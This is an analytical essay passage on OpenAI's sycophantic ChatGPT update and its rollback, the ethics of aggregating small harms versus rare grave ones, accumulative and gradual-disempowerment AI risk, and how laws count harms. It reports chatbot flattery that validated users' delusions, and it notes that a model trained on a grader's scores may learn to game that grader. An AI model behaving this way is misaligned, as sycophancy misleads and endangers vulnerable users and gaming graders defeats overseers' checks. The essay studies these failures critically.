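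The general tests of usefulness and behaviour looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which the company gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The objections came from testers whose job was to talk to the model and judge how it felt, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Accounts of what they said don't quite agree. OpenAI says some testers found the model slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing because some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. OpenAI went with the numbers over the testers' objections, and later called this the wrong decision.

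The A/B test counted flattery as a success, so a bigger test would only have made OpenAI more confident that users liked it. Anthropic's ratings later showed the same preference for risky conversations.

The company also had some reason to distrust frequent use as a sign of quality. In the autumn of 2024 it had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This could be because lonely people use it more, but even then a rise in daily visits wouldn't show whether the company is helping people or making them dependent.

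### What can be estimated about the harm

Exposure is easier to estimate. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so HH reached at most roughly that many people. At the June 2025 rate of 2.6 billion messages a day, ChatGPT would have handled about 10 billion messages in four days. HH probably handled fewer, because ChatGPT was still growing and some people used other models.

The failure rate is unknown, since OpenAI didn't publish the share of HH's replies that were sycophantic. The severity is even less certain. Most people who read that their business idea was brilliant presumably laughed or felt pleased. If one message in a million led to a decision someone came to regret, there were about 10,000 such decisions, or about 100 if the rate was one in 100 million.

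Mental health professionals told the Times that the most vulnerable users include people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. Among 500 million users, that would be 25 million to 75 million people. Not everyone prone to delusions has one, and nobody knows how many of these people had the kind of conversation in which flattery is dangerous.

The harm that HH added is also only the harm beyond what GG would have caused, because users would otherwise have had GG. If someone with a delusion would have got agreement from either version, withdrawing HH made no difference to them.

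OpenAI is in a good position to measure that difference. It moved nearly everyone to a new model within about a day, then back four days later. If it has kept enough of the conversations, it could compare signs of delusion or distress before, during and after. Neither of its accounts includes such a comparison. In the spring of 2025 the company wasn't yet searching conversations for distress, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The comparison would miss slower effects, such as a business that fails a year later.

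Individual cases don't supply the missing information. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't attribute any of these crises to HH alone. Adam Raine, the California teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, weeks before HH came out. Some other crises lasted weeks or months, much longer than HH was in use.

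### The sycophancy that stayed

GG, the version OpenAI restored, was more balanced than HH, as OpenAI said, but it was still sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

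Signs of trouble had appeared before HH existed. In March, Altman and other leaders received a stream of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

OpenAI adjusted the system prompt of the restored model, but experts had warned that this sort of fix wouldn't be enough. They said that sycophancy affects the whole industry and that removing it would take larger changes to how companies train models (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI did change the training for GPT-5, released on August 7, by having a grader score replies for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal.

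OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. The results from real conversations are more convincing, because a model trained on a grader's scores may just learn to get good scores from that grader. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users, though the card doesn't give absolute rates.

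These figures allow a rough comparison between the four days of HH and the 100 days from the rollback to GPT-5. If GPT-4o usually produced m sycophantic replies per day, and a model like GPT-5 would have produced 69% fewer, the restored version produced 69m more over the 100 days than that model would have. If HH produced x times as many per day as GG, its four days added 4(x − 1)m. The two totals would be equal if x were about 18.

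If GG flattered people in more than about 5.5% of its replies, HH can't have been 18 times as sycophantic, because its rate would have to exceed 100%. But HH's flattery was probably worse per reply. If each of its sycophantic replies did twice as much damage as one of GG's, HH would need to have produced about nine times as many to do as much total harm. The comparison assumes that daily use stayed the same and that GG was about as sycophantic as the later GPT-4o in OpenAI's test. It also uses a model that didn't exist in April as the baseline. Still, the restored version could easily have done more total harm than the one OpenAI withdrew.

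OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, but people protested, and the company brought it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explains that some of them wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, so that was at most about 900,000 people.

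Those who had stayed with GPT-4o were probably among the most attached to it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who tried to recreate the model before it disappeared. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could also keep using the original in their own products. So OpenAI needed about a day to restore GG, but more than nine months to remove GPT-4o for all ChatGPT users.

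### Two ways to read the episode

People who expect early failures to stay bounded can point to how quickly OpenAI acted. The correction reached nearly everyone at once, just as the fault had. HH could also do little except talk, so it could cause little damage unless somebody acted on its advice. The A/B test had hidden the problem because the average participant liked HH, but after the release, enough of the hundreds of millions of users were annoyed to make it obvious.

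OpenAI's testers had already noticed something wrong before the mass release, which weakens this argument. The company only needed to be convinced that the fault mattered, and a much smaller release could have done that with far less harm. If one user in 100,000 complained publicly, releasing HH to 1% of users would still have produced about 50 complaints, and the other 99% would never have used it.

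On the reach view, the more worrying fact is that users liked the product. HH flattered users so much that people mocked it, which exposed the fault. GG's milder flattery gave them less to post about, and it stayed for months. Even if HH shows that a company can find and reverse a conspicuous fault in days, most of the harm may come from faults that last because users find them pleasant.

I find the second reading more persuasive for sycophancy, though not because the fault was impossible to find.

 

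Altman had publicly acknowledged that more than one update was too sycophantic, but OpenAI still kept GG for its other strengths. How quickly a company corrects a fault therefore depends on what it is willing to give up to fix it, as well as on whether it notices the fault.

### What OpenAI changed

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI had said little about the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle, so it promised to describe even small updates and their known limitations in future.

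Later system cards, the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models, show some of this. The GPT-5 card has a section on sycophancy. By November 2025, the company's standard pre-release checks included tests for emotional reliance and for signs of psychosis or mania, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

GPT-5.1 also put some pressure on the new process. In October, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, had told staff that the safer GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year-end. GPT-5.1 Instant, released the next month, was more conversational, and OpenAI says feedback from people who missed GPT-4o directly shaped it. On the hard tests for mental health and emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 but better than the August version.

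OpenAI released it anyway and said it would keep investigating. That may have been reasonable, since the declines were small. Early measurements from real use suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a slight decline on emotional reliance. Both estimates had wide margins of error because, according to the card, bad replies in these situations are very rare and A/B tests are small.

The tests have since become more realistic. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used simulated users who adapted their messages to the model's replies, and graded every reply. This should better catch a model whose replies start out sensible but gradually come to support a delusion. Astra did better than its predecessor on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

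None of these tests directly measures ordinary flattery, such as praise for a bad business plan. The GPT-5.1 card has no separate sycophancy score, and neither do the safety, health and alignment sections of the Astra card. OpenAI may well run such a test internally, but outsiders can't use these cards to compare the newer models with the GPT-5 results from August 2025.

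## How to weigh many small harms against one catastrophe

Suppose a faulty chatbot update wastes ten minutes for each of 100 million people. Together they lose a billion minutes, which is about 1,900 years, or 24 lifetimes of 80 years. A critic could say that the update used up 24 human lives, while the developer could say that nobody lost more than ten minutes. They agree on the facts, so better data won't settle which of them has described the harm properly.

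Whether small harms add up without limit matters for the claim that early AI failures do only bounded damage. If they do, a weak system with enough users can do as much harm as a disaster. Otherwise, even a huge number of annoyances may never be as bad as one.

### The case for adding up

In one of Parfit's examples, a thousand torturers each press a button once. Each press makes a thousand victims' pain worse by an amount too small for any of them to notice. After a thousand presses the victims are in severe pain, yet each torturer can say that his own press made no noticeable difference. Parfit thought they had all acted wrongly. An average press adds a thousandth of the full torture to each of a thousand people, so it causes as much pain in total as torturing one person.

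Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we shouldn't ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but she finds Parfit's main arguments "highly questionable", including his claim that a pain can become slightly less bad without the person noticing. Parfit later dropped a different claim, that we sometimes need to look at what a group does together to see why its members act wrongly. He called this a mistake in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988). He still counted small harms, and the small effect of each act matters more to the argument if we needn't appeal to what the group does.

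The torturers' case is a good model of what happens to a person who uses many slightly harmful products. An app that wastes ten minutes a week does its users little harm, but someone with 50 such apps loses more than eight hours a week. Each developer can still truthfully say that its own share is trivial.

Parfit's case fits the faulty update less well, because his victims all end up in agony, while none of the 100 million chatbot users suffers more than a minor annoyance. The 24 lost lifetimes are a sum of small losses across all the users, and no single person loses a lifetime.

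Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that small harms can add up across people too. He asks whether enough mild headaches could be worse than one death. Most people say no, but they would probably accept two other comparisons:

- One death is less bad than a million broken legs.
- A million broken legs are less bad than ten billion mild headaches.

If one death is less bad than many cases of some intermediate harm, and those cases together are less bad than ten billion mild headaches, then one death is less bad than ten billion mild headaches. This assumes that "less bad than" carries over from one comparison to the next. Someone who thinks the jumps in severity are too large can add more steps, such as broken ankles and sprains.

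One way to resist the conclusion that enough headaches could be worse than a death is to say that no number of lesser injuries could be as bad as a death. Norcross replies that this makes a single death worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. Another way is to deny that if A is less bad than B, and B is less bad than C, then A must be less bad than C. Norcross responds by imagining a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the death is less bad than the broken legs, the broken legs less bad than the headaches, and the headaches less bad than the death, every choice is worse than some other, and the driver can't do anything permissible.

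Norcross also thinks that most people already trade lives for convenience. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many American lives each year, but few people think the country has a duty to impose one. He considers several possible differences between this and trading a life for headaches. One is that drivers choose the risk, but he answers that children and people who breathe the exhaust fumes don't.

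Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption and that his speed limit analogy is dubious. The speed limit is easier to accept partly because most of the people it puts at risk also get where they're going faster. Most chatbot users likewise benefit from the product that puts them at risk, but a relative whom a deluded user attacks does not.

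Parfit argued in 2003 that a principle can seem humane in a single case but leave everyone worse off when people follow it repeatedly. His example was the principle that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. If a community of a million people followed it once for the benefit of each member, everyone would gain a year. If they chose the minutes every time instead, everyone would gain about a million minutes, or almost two years.

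This argument is relevant to AI companies because they make similar choices with every update, but it works only if the losses fall on different users over time. If the same vulnerable users lose a year each time while everyone else gains minutes, those gains don't compensate the users who lose.

### The man in the transmitter room

The best-known example against adding up small harms comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match will last another hour, and his injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait.

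Scanlon thinks they should rescue Jones immediately, however many people are watching. For someone who adds up harms, the answer depends on the size of the audience. With a million viewers, an immediate rescue makes them miss a total of 15 million minutes of football and spares Jones 60 minutes of agony. The rescue is then right only if a minute of agony is more than 250,000 times as bad as a minute of missed football. With a billion viewers, it would have to be more than 250 million times as bad.

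Many philosophers find Scanlon's answer obvious. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that it reflects ordinary moral convictions, though he was writing during a World Cup and may not have been entirely serious.

Scanlon's explanation is that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) describes how this is usually tested, by comparing people's complaints one at a time. Jones can complain of an hour of agony, while each viewer can complain of at most fifteen missed minutes. Nobody experiences the combined disappointment of a billion viewers, so nobody can complain about it. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon writes that developing his specific moral theory may have been a mistake, but one can give up the theory and still want to rescue Jones.

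Parfit preferred to give extra weight to harms to people who are already badly off. Jones's agony could then easily outweigh the pleasure of a million viewers, but as long as the extra weight is finite, enough viewers would still outweigh him. Defenders of adding up harms and benefits can accept this and say that our intuitions are unreliable for such large numbers, since most people react to a million viewers much as they do to a billion.

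Partial aggregation is a compromise under which a harm counts against a graver one only if it is serious enough by comparison. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, gives the example that many lost limbs can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, likewise defends counting numbers in some trade-offs and not in others. Partial aggregation matches what most people think about Jones and about headaches, but, as Francis acknowledges, it leads to the same sort of circle as Norcross's trolley.

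Under partial aggregation, most of the millions of wrong answers that Google's AI Overviews gives each hour would be irrelevant to any comparison with a death. Even a billion answers that misdate a museum would never be as bad as killing someone, but the few answers that lead to serious injury would still count.

The objection to adding up harms also applies only to conflicts between small harms and grave ones. If nobody's life is at stake, even Scanlon can say that wasting ten minutes for each of 100 million people is worse than wasting ten minutes for one person, and that the developer should fix the fault.

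But learning by release does involve such a conflict, because it accepts early harm to prevent graver harm later. If the early harm is only wasted minutes, Scanlon's view supports early release, since on that view no number of annoyed users can outweigh the people saved by what is learned. The argument is much weaker if the early harm includes deaths.

### A few unknown people who suffer gravely

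Suppose a chatbot with 1.2 billion users gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mental health crisis. The risk gives no single user much to complain about, because people run larger risks for trivial reasons. But about 1,200 people will die. Each death is a severe harm to one person, not a sum of small harms to many, so each of the 1,200 has as much to complain about as Jones.

Refusing to add up headaches therefore doesn't justify ignoring rare, grave harms. Scanlon's example concerns harms that are minor, not harms that are unlikely.

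Some contractualists, as followers of Scanlon's approach are called, still discount a person's complaint by how unlikely the harm was beforehand. Steuwer discusses three cases by the philosopher Michael Otsuka that test this. A comet carrying a deadly pathogen is approaching the United States, and the government can stop it in either of two ways. One will cost Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, his leg. The other will put 40 million Californians at risk. The cases differ in how that risk works:

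- **Dust.** A cloud will kill the one Californian who has a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is.
- **Wheel.** A giant roulette wheel in the sky will pick one Californian at random and kill that person.
- **Guns.** Each Californian has a gun overhead with a one-in-40-million chance of firing, independently of the others. There is a 63% chance that at least one person will die.

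Each Californian's risk looks the same in all three cases. If we discounted every complaint by the probability of harm, we would save Bob's leg even in Dust, where somebody is certain to die. Steuwer thinks this would be wrong, because the person with the predisposition already exists and will die if the government releases the dust. But he would save the leg in Wheel, because no particular person is certain to die before the wheel spins. Otsuka would let Bob lose his leg in both Dust and Wheel.

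Chatbot failures resemble both Dust and Guns. A user with an undiagnosed tendency to psychosis is like the Californian with the genetic predisposition. But a model's replies vary, so which vulnerable users get a harmful one also depends partly on chance. On Steuwer's view, a developer might have to give more weight to deaths that depend on a hidden predisposition than to the same number of deaths that depend on chance. That is hard to accept if the developer can expect about 1,200 deaths in either case. If the risks are independent, the chance that fewer than 1,000 people die is then below one in a million.

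Francis gives a starker example. A lottery will choose 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die, and we can save either those 800 or one Californian called Ted. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, while Ted is certain to die without our help. A view that weighs each person's complaint by their chance of being harmed can imply that we should save Ted. Francis thinks this is clearly false. Steuwer defends it on the ground that the New Yorkers' risks are truly a matter of chance, but letting 800 people die to save one is a serious objection to the theory.

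Norcross also argues that killing people is no better when the killer doesn't know their names. If a governor dropped a hydrogen bomb on New York after a disaster, without finding out who the survivors were, that would be no better than ordering soldiers to write down the survivors' names and kill them.

*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross 1998) also uses small risks to connect deaths with headaches. If five million people each take a one-in-a-million risk of dying, five will die on average, so one death seems better than all of them taking the risk. But all of them taking the risk seems better than all of them having a day-long headache. Together, these judgments imply that one death is better than five million day-long headaches. Someone could reject that conclusion by refusing to add up the tiny risks, but would then have trouble explaining why it is wrong to let the 800 New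 Yorkers die.

The same tension exists in public health. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that discounting complaints by their probability fits our intuitions in many, but perhaps not all, of the cases that interested Rose.

So the moral argument depends on how the harm from social media or chatbots is distributed. Scanlon's example is a reason to doubt that the total is comparable to a disaster if everybody feels very slightly worse, but not if a small minority become seriously ill.

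### Equal expected harm and unequal risk

Two choices can have the same expected harm but differ in how the harm is spread. Zameska discusses a principle called Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss, which some philosophers want contractualists to accept. Victor Tadros, whom Steuwer cites, thinks the spread matters as well. He compares two choices that each kill one person on average. The first is certain to kill exactly one person, while the second has a 25% chance of killing nobody, a 50% chance of killing one and a 25% chance of killing two.

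Whatever the right moral answer, the spread has a practical effect on how much a developer can learn. The table compares two invented systems.

| | Steady harm | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does each year | Kills 100 people | Has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people |
| Expected deaths in the first year | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of no deaths in ten years | 0% | 99.9% |
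| Expected deaths over ten years if nobody fixes the fault | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths over ten years if the developer fixes it a year after deaths begin | 100 | About 1,000 |

Learning from experience prevents 90% of the deaths from the steady harm but almost none of the deaths from the catastrophe, because the developer has nothing to learn from until a million people are dead. If the catastrophe destroyed society's ability to respond, or killed everyone, nobody could use the lesson.

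This is the best reason for thinking that only a concentrated catastrophe breaks the case for learning by release. A death is irreversible for the person who dies, but a society that loses 100 people can usually still find out why and protect the rest. The strategy depends on society's ability to recover, not on whether each victim can. (The people who die before the developer finds the fault could fairly object to the strategy anyway.)

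The advantage disappears if nobody notices the steady harm, as can happen with flattery that people enjoy. A widely used system can also cause a single catastrophe, such as the loss of data on almost every device at once.

Francis imagines a choice between saving 100 Texans from certain death and sparing eight million New Yorkers a one-in-10,000 chance of all dying together. On the most common versions of partial aggregation, we should save the Texans because each New Yorker's risk is so small. Francis thinks we should protect the New Yorkers, because the expected number of deaths among them is 800 and, if the disaster happens, every victim suffers as grave a harm as a Texan would. If he is right, people who refuse to add up minor harms such as headaches should still take unlikely disasters seriously.

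### Damage that builds up

The distinction between recoverable harms and a single catastrophe may be too simple. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that small harms can gradually remove a society's ability to recover. She is writing about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which would exclude any series of smaller harms.

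Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive risk" for the familiar picture in which an extremely capable AI causes a sudden disaster. She contrasts it with "accumulative risk", in which many smaller disruptions weaken the economy, political institutions and public trust until some further event causes an irreversible collapse.

A simple model shows how small harms could make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than its resilience, which starts at 100. Each year, AI-related disruptions reduce resilience by 5 points and people restore 3. After 25 years resilience is down to 50, so a shock of 60, which the society could once have survived, now causes a collapse. Resilience falls because total damage outpaces repair, even if each disruption does little damage. If people repaired at least 5 points' worth of damage a year, resilience would never fall.

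In Kasirzadeh's account, a failure that does little damage in one year could be disastrous in another. The formula for aggregate harm can't represent this, because it gives every failure the same average severity regardless of when it happens.

She illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments use AI for mass surveillance. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, and people distrust each other and their governments too much to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

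Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The second is that nobody can track so many interacting causes. She thinks this makes the risk more important to monitor, though she accepts that researchers still need to find reliable warning signs and test the idea in simulations.

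Her scenario is weaker evidence about minor failures than it appears, because an attack that blacks out three continents would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society, and an AI that could carry it out would be very capable. She also compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission does little. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, while wasted minutes don't build up. A convincing case that small AI harms accumulate would have to identify their lasting effects, such as lost trust, lost skills or dependence on a product.

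*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that doesn't require AI systems to fail in the usual sense. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. If AI does most of the work, companies will need workers less, and people may have less money to influence what companies produce.

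States that live off oil money tend to depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar of governments that live off taxes on AI profits. Human police and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but AI replacements might not. The process could therefore be effectively irreversible, because the usual ways to reverse a bad policy, such as voting, strikes and protest, would all become less effective as it continued.

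Fixing one part could make another worse. If the state gave people an income after they lost their jobs, they would depend on the state more than the state depended on them. Each company or government would also have a good reason to adopt AI, because competitors that adopted it would pull ahead.

This is a serious problem for learning by release, because every system could do exactly what its owner asked and pass every test. But Kulveit and colleagues are worried about AI that outcompetes people in almost all kinds of work, so their argument doesn't show that weak systems are dangerous. Chatbots that give bad advice to a billion people might increase dependence on AI, but they wouldn't by themselves take power from voters or workers. The argument therefore fits better with the view that reach grows with capability than with the view that reach alone determines the scale of harm.

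Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both papers leave out how people would respond. He says the feedback loops in the papers only make things worse, while people actually form movements, demand new laws and refuse to use things they dislike. Some of these responses could slow or reverse the process, and others could themselves cause a sudden conflict. He also argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives.

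He is right that neither paper gives resistance much power, but the criticism is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and in one of her examples citizens resist surveillance and the government responds by increasing it. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and organize, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence both policy and public opinion.

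Recent events partly support each side. States sued OpenAI, and Meta agreed to change how its apps treat teenagers, the sort of resistance Jedlička has in mind. But Meta's settlement came 22 years after Facebook opened, and OpenAI's long withdrawal of GPT-4o shows on a small scale how attachment to a product can make a change harder to reverse. These events don't come close to showing that ordinary harms from chatbots could end in a permanent loss of control, but they do suggest that a developer should ask what would be hard to undo as well as how many people each fault affects.

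### What the rules count

Lawmakers and companies also have to decide which harms to count. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

The incident must also be of a listed kind. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mentions a model helping with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

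Deaths that happen one at a time don't reach SB 53's threshold, because each would normally be a separate incident. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among 1.2 billion users by 1%, about 1,080 more people would die each year, more than 20 times that threshold. A lawyer might argue that all the harm from one bad update is a single incident, but flattery and bad advice still aren't on the law's list.

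SB 53 also selects models by the computing used to train them. According to PolicyRisk, the threshold is 10^26 operations, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large. These definitions don't include the number of users, although revenue is loosely related to it. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and could recommend a different approach.

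A single-incident rule has a practical advantage, because investigators can count the victims of an explosion or a cyberattack more easily than they can estimate how many suicides a chatbot caused. Companies that cause harms SB 53 doesn't cover may still be breaking other laws, as the plaintiffs in the product liability and consumer protection cases against OpenAI allege.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for the most serious risks, sets a much higher threshold. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. OpenAI announced this version in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025) and confirmed in May 2026 that the framework remained the foundation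 of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

That definition of severe harm doesn't require a single incident, so thousands of separate deaths could in principle be enough. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A slow rise in suicides would involve irreversible deaths, but it might not be measurable, since even a 1% change is nearly impossible to detect.

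European law gives reach a more explicit role. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this as risk from highly capable models that have a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or their harmful effects on health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate other models, based on criteria that include the number of users. Capability still matters most in deciding which models the rules cover, but reach is part of the reason for covering them.

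The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, applies its strictest duties to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Even those with simple recommendation systems must assess their systemic risks at least once a year, including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and take steps to reduce them. The Act's introductory text suggests considering how many people a harm could affect, whether it is irreversible and how hard it would be to repair.

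| Rule | What triggers it | Could many separate harms count? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Not unless they come from the same listed incident |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Possibly, if the risk also meets the other conditions |
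| AI Act's rules on systemic risk | A highly capable general-purpose model | Yes |
| Digital Services Act's strictest duties | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yes |

Counting many separate harms doesn't require adding them into a single total. Neither European law specifies how many wasted minutes would equal a death, and both leave much of the first assessment to the company.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company complies with both SB 53 and the AI Act's code of practice. Its definition of systemic risk includes California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the first three, but says its work on manipulation is still at an early stage and that monitoring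 after release may work better than testing beforehand. None of the four categories is about a chatbot that worsens a user's delusions or makes a lonely person dependent on it. OpenAI tests for those problems separately and reports the results as scores in its system cards, without estimating how many people the remaining failures will harm.
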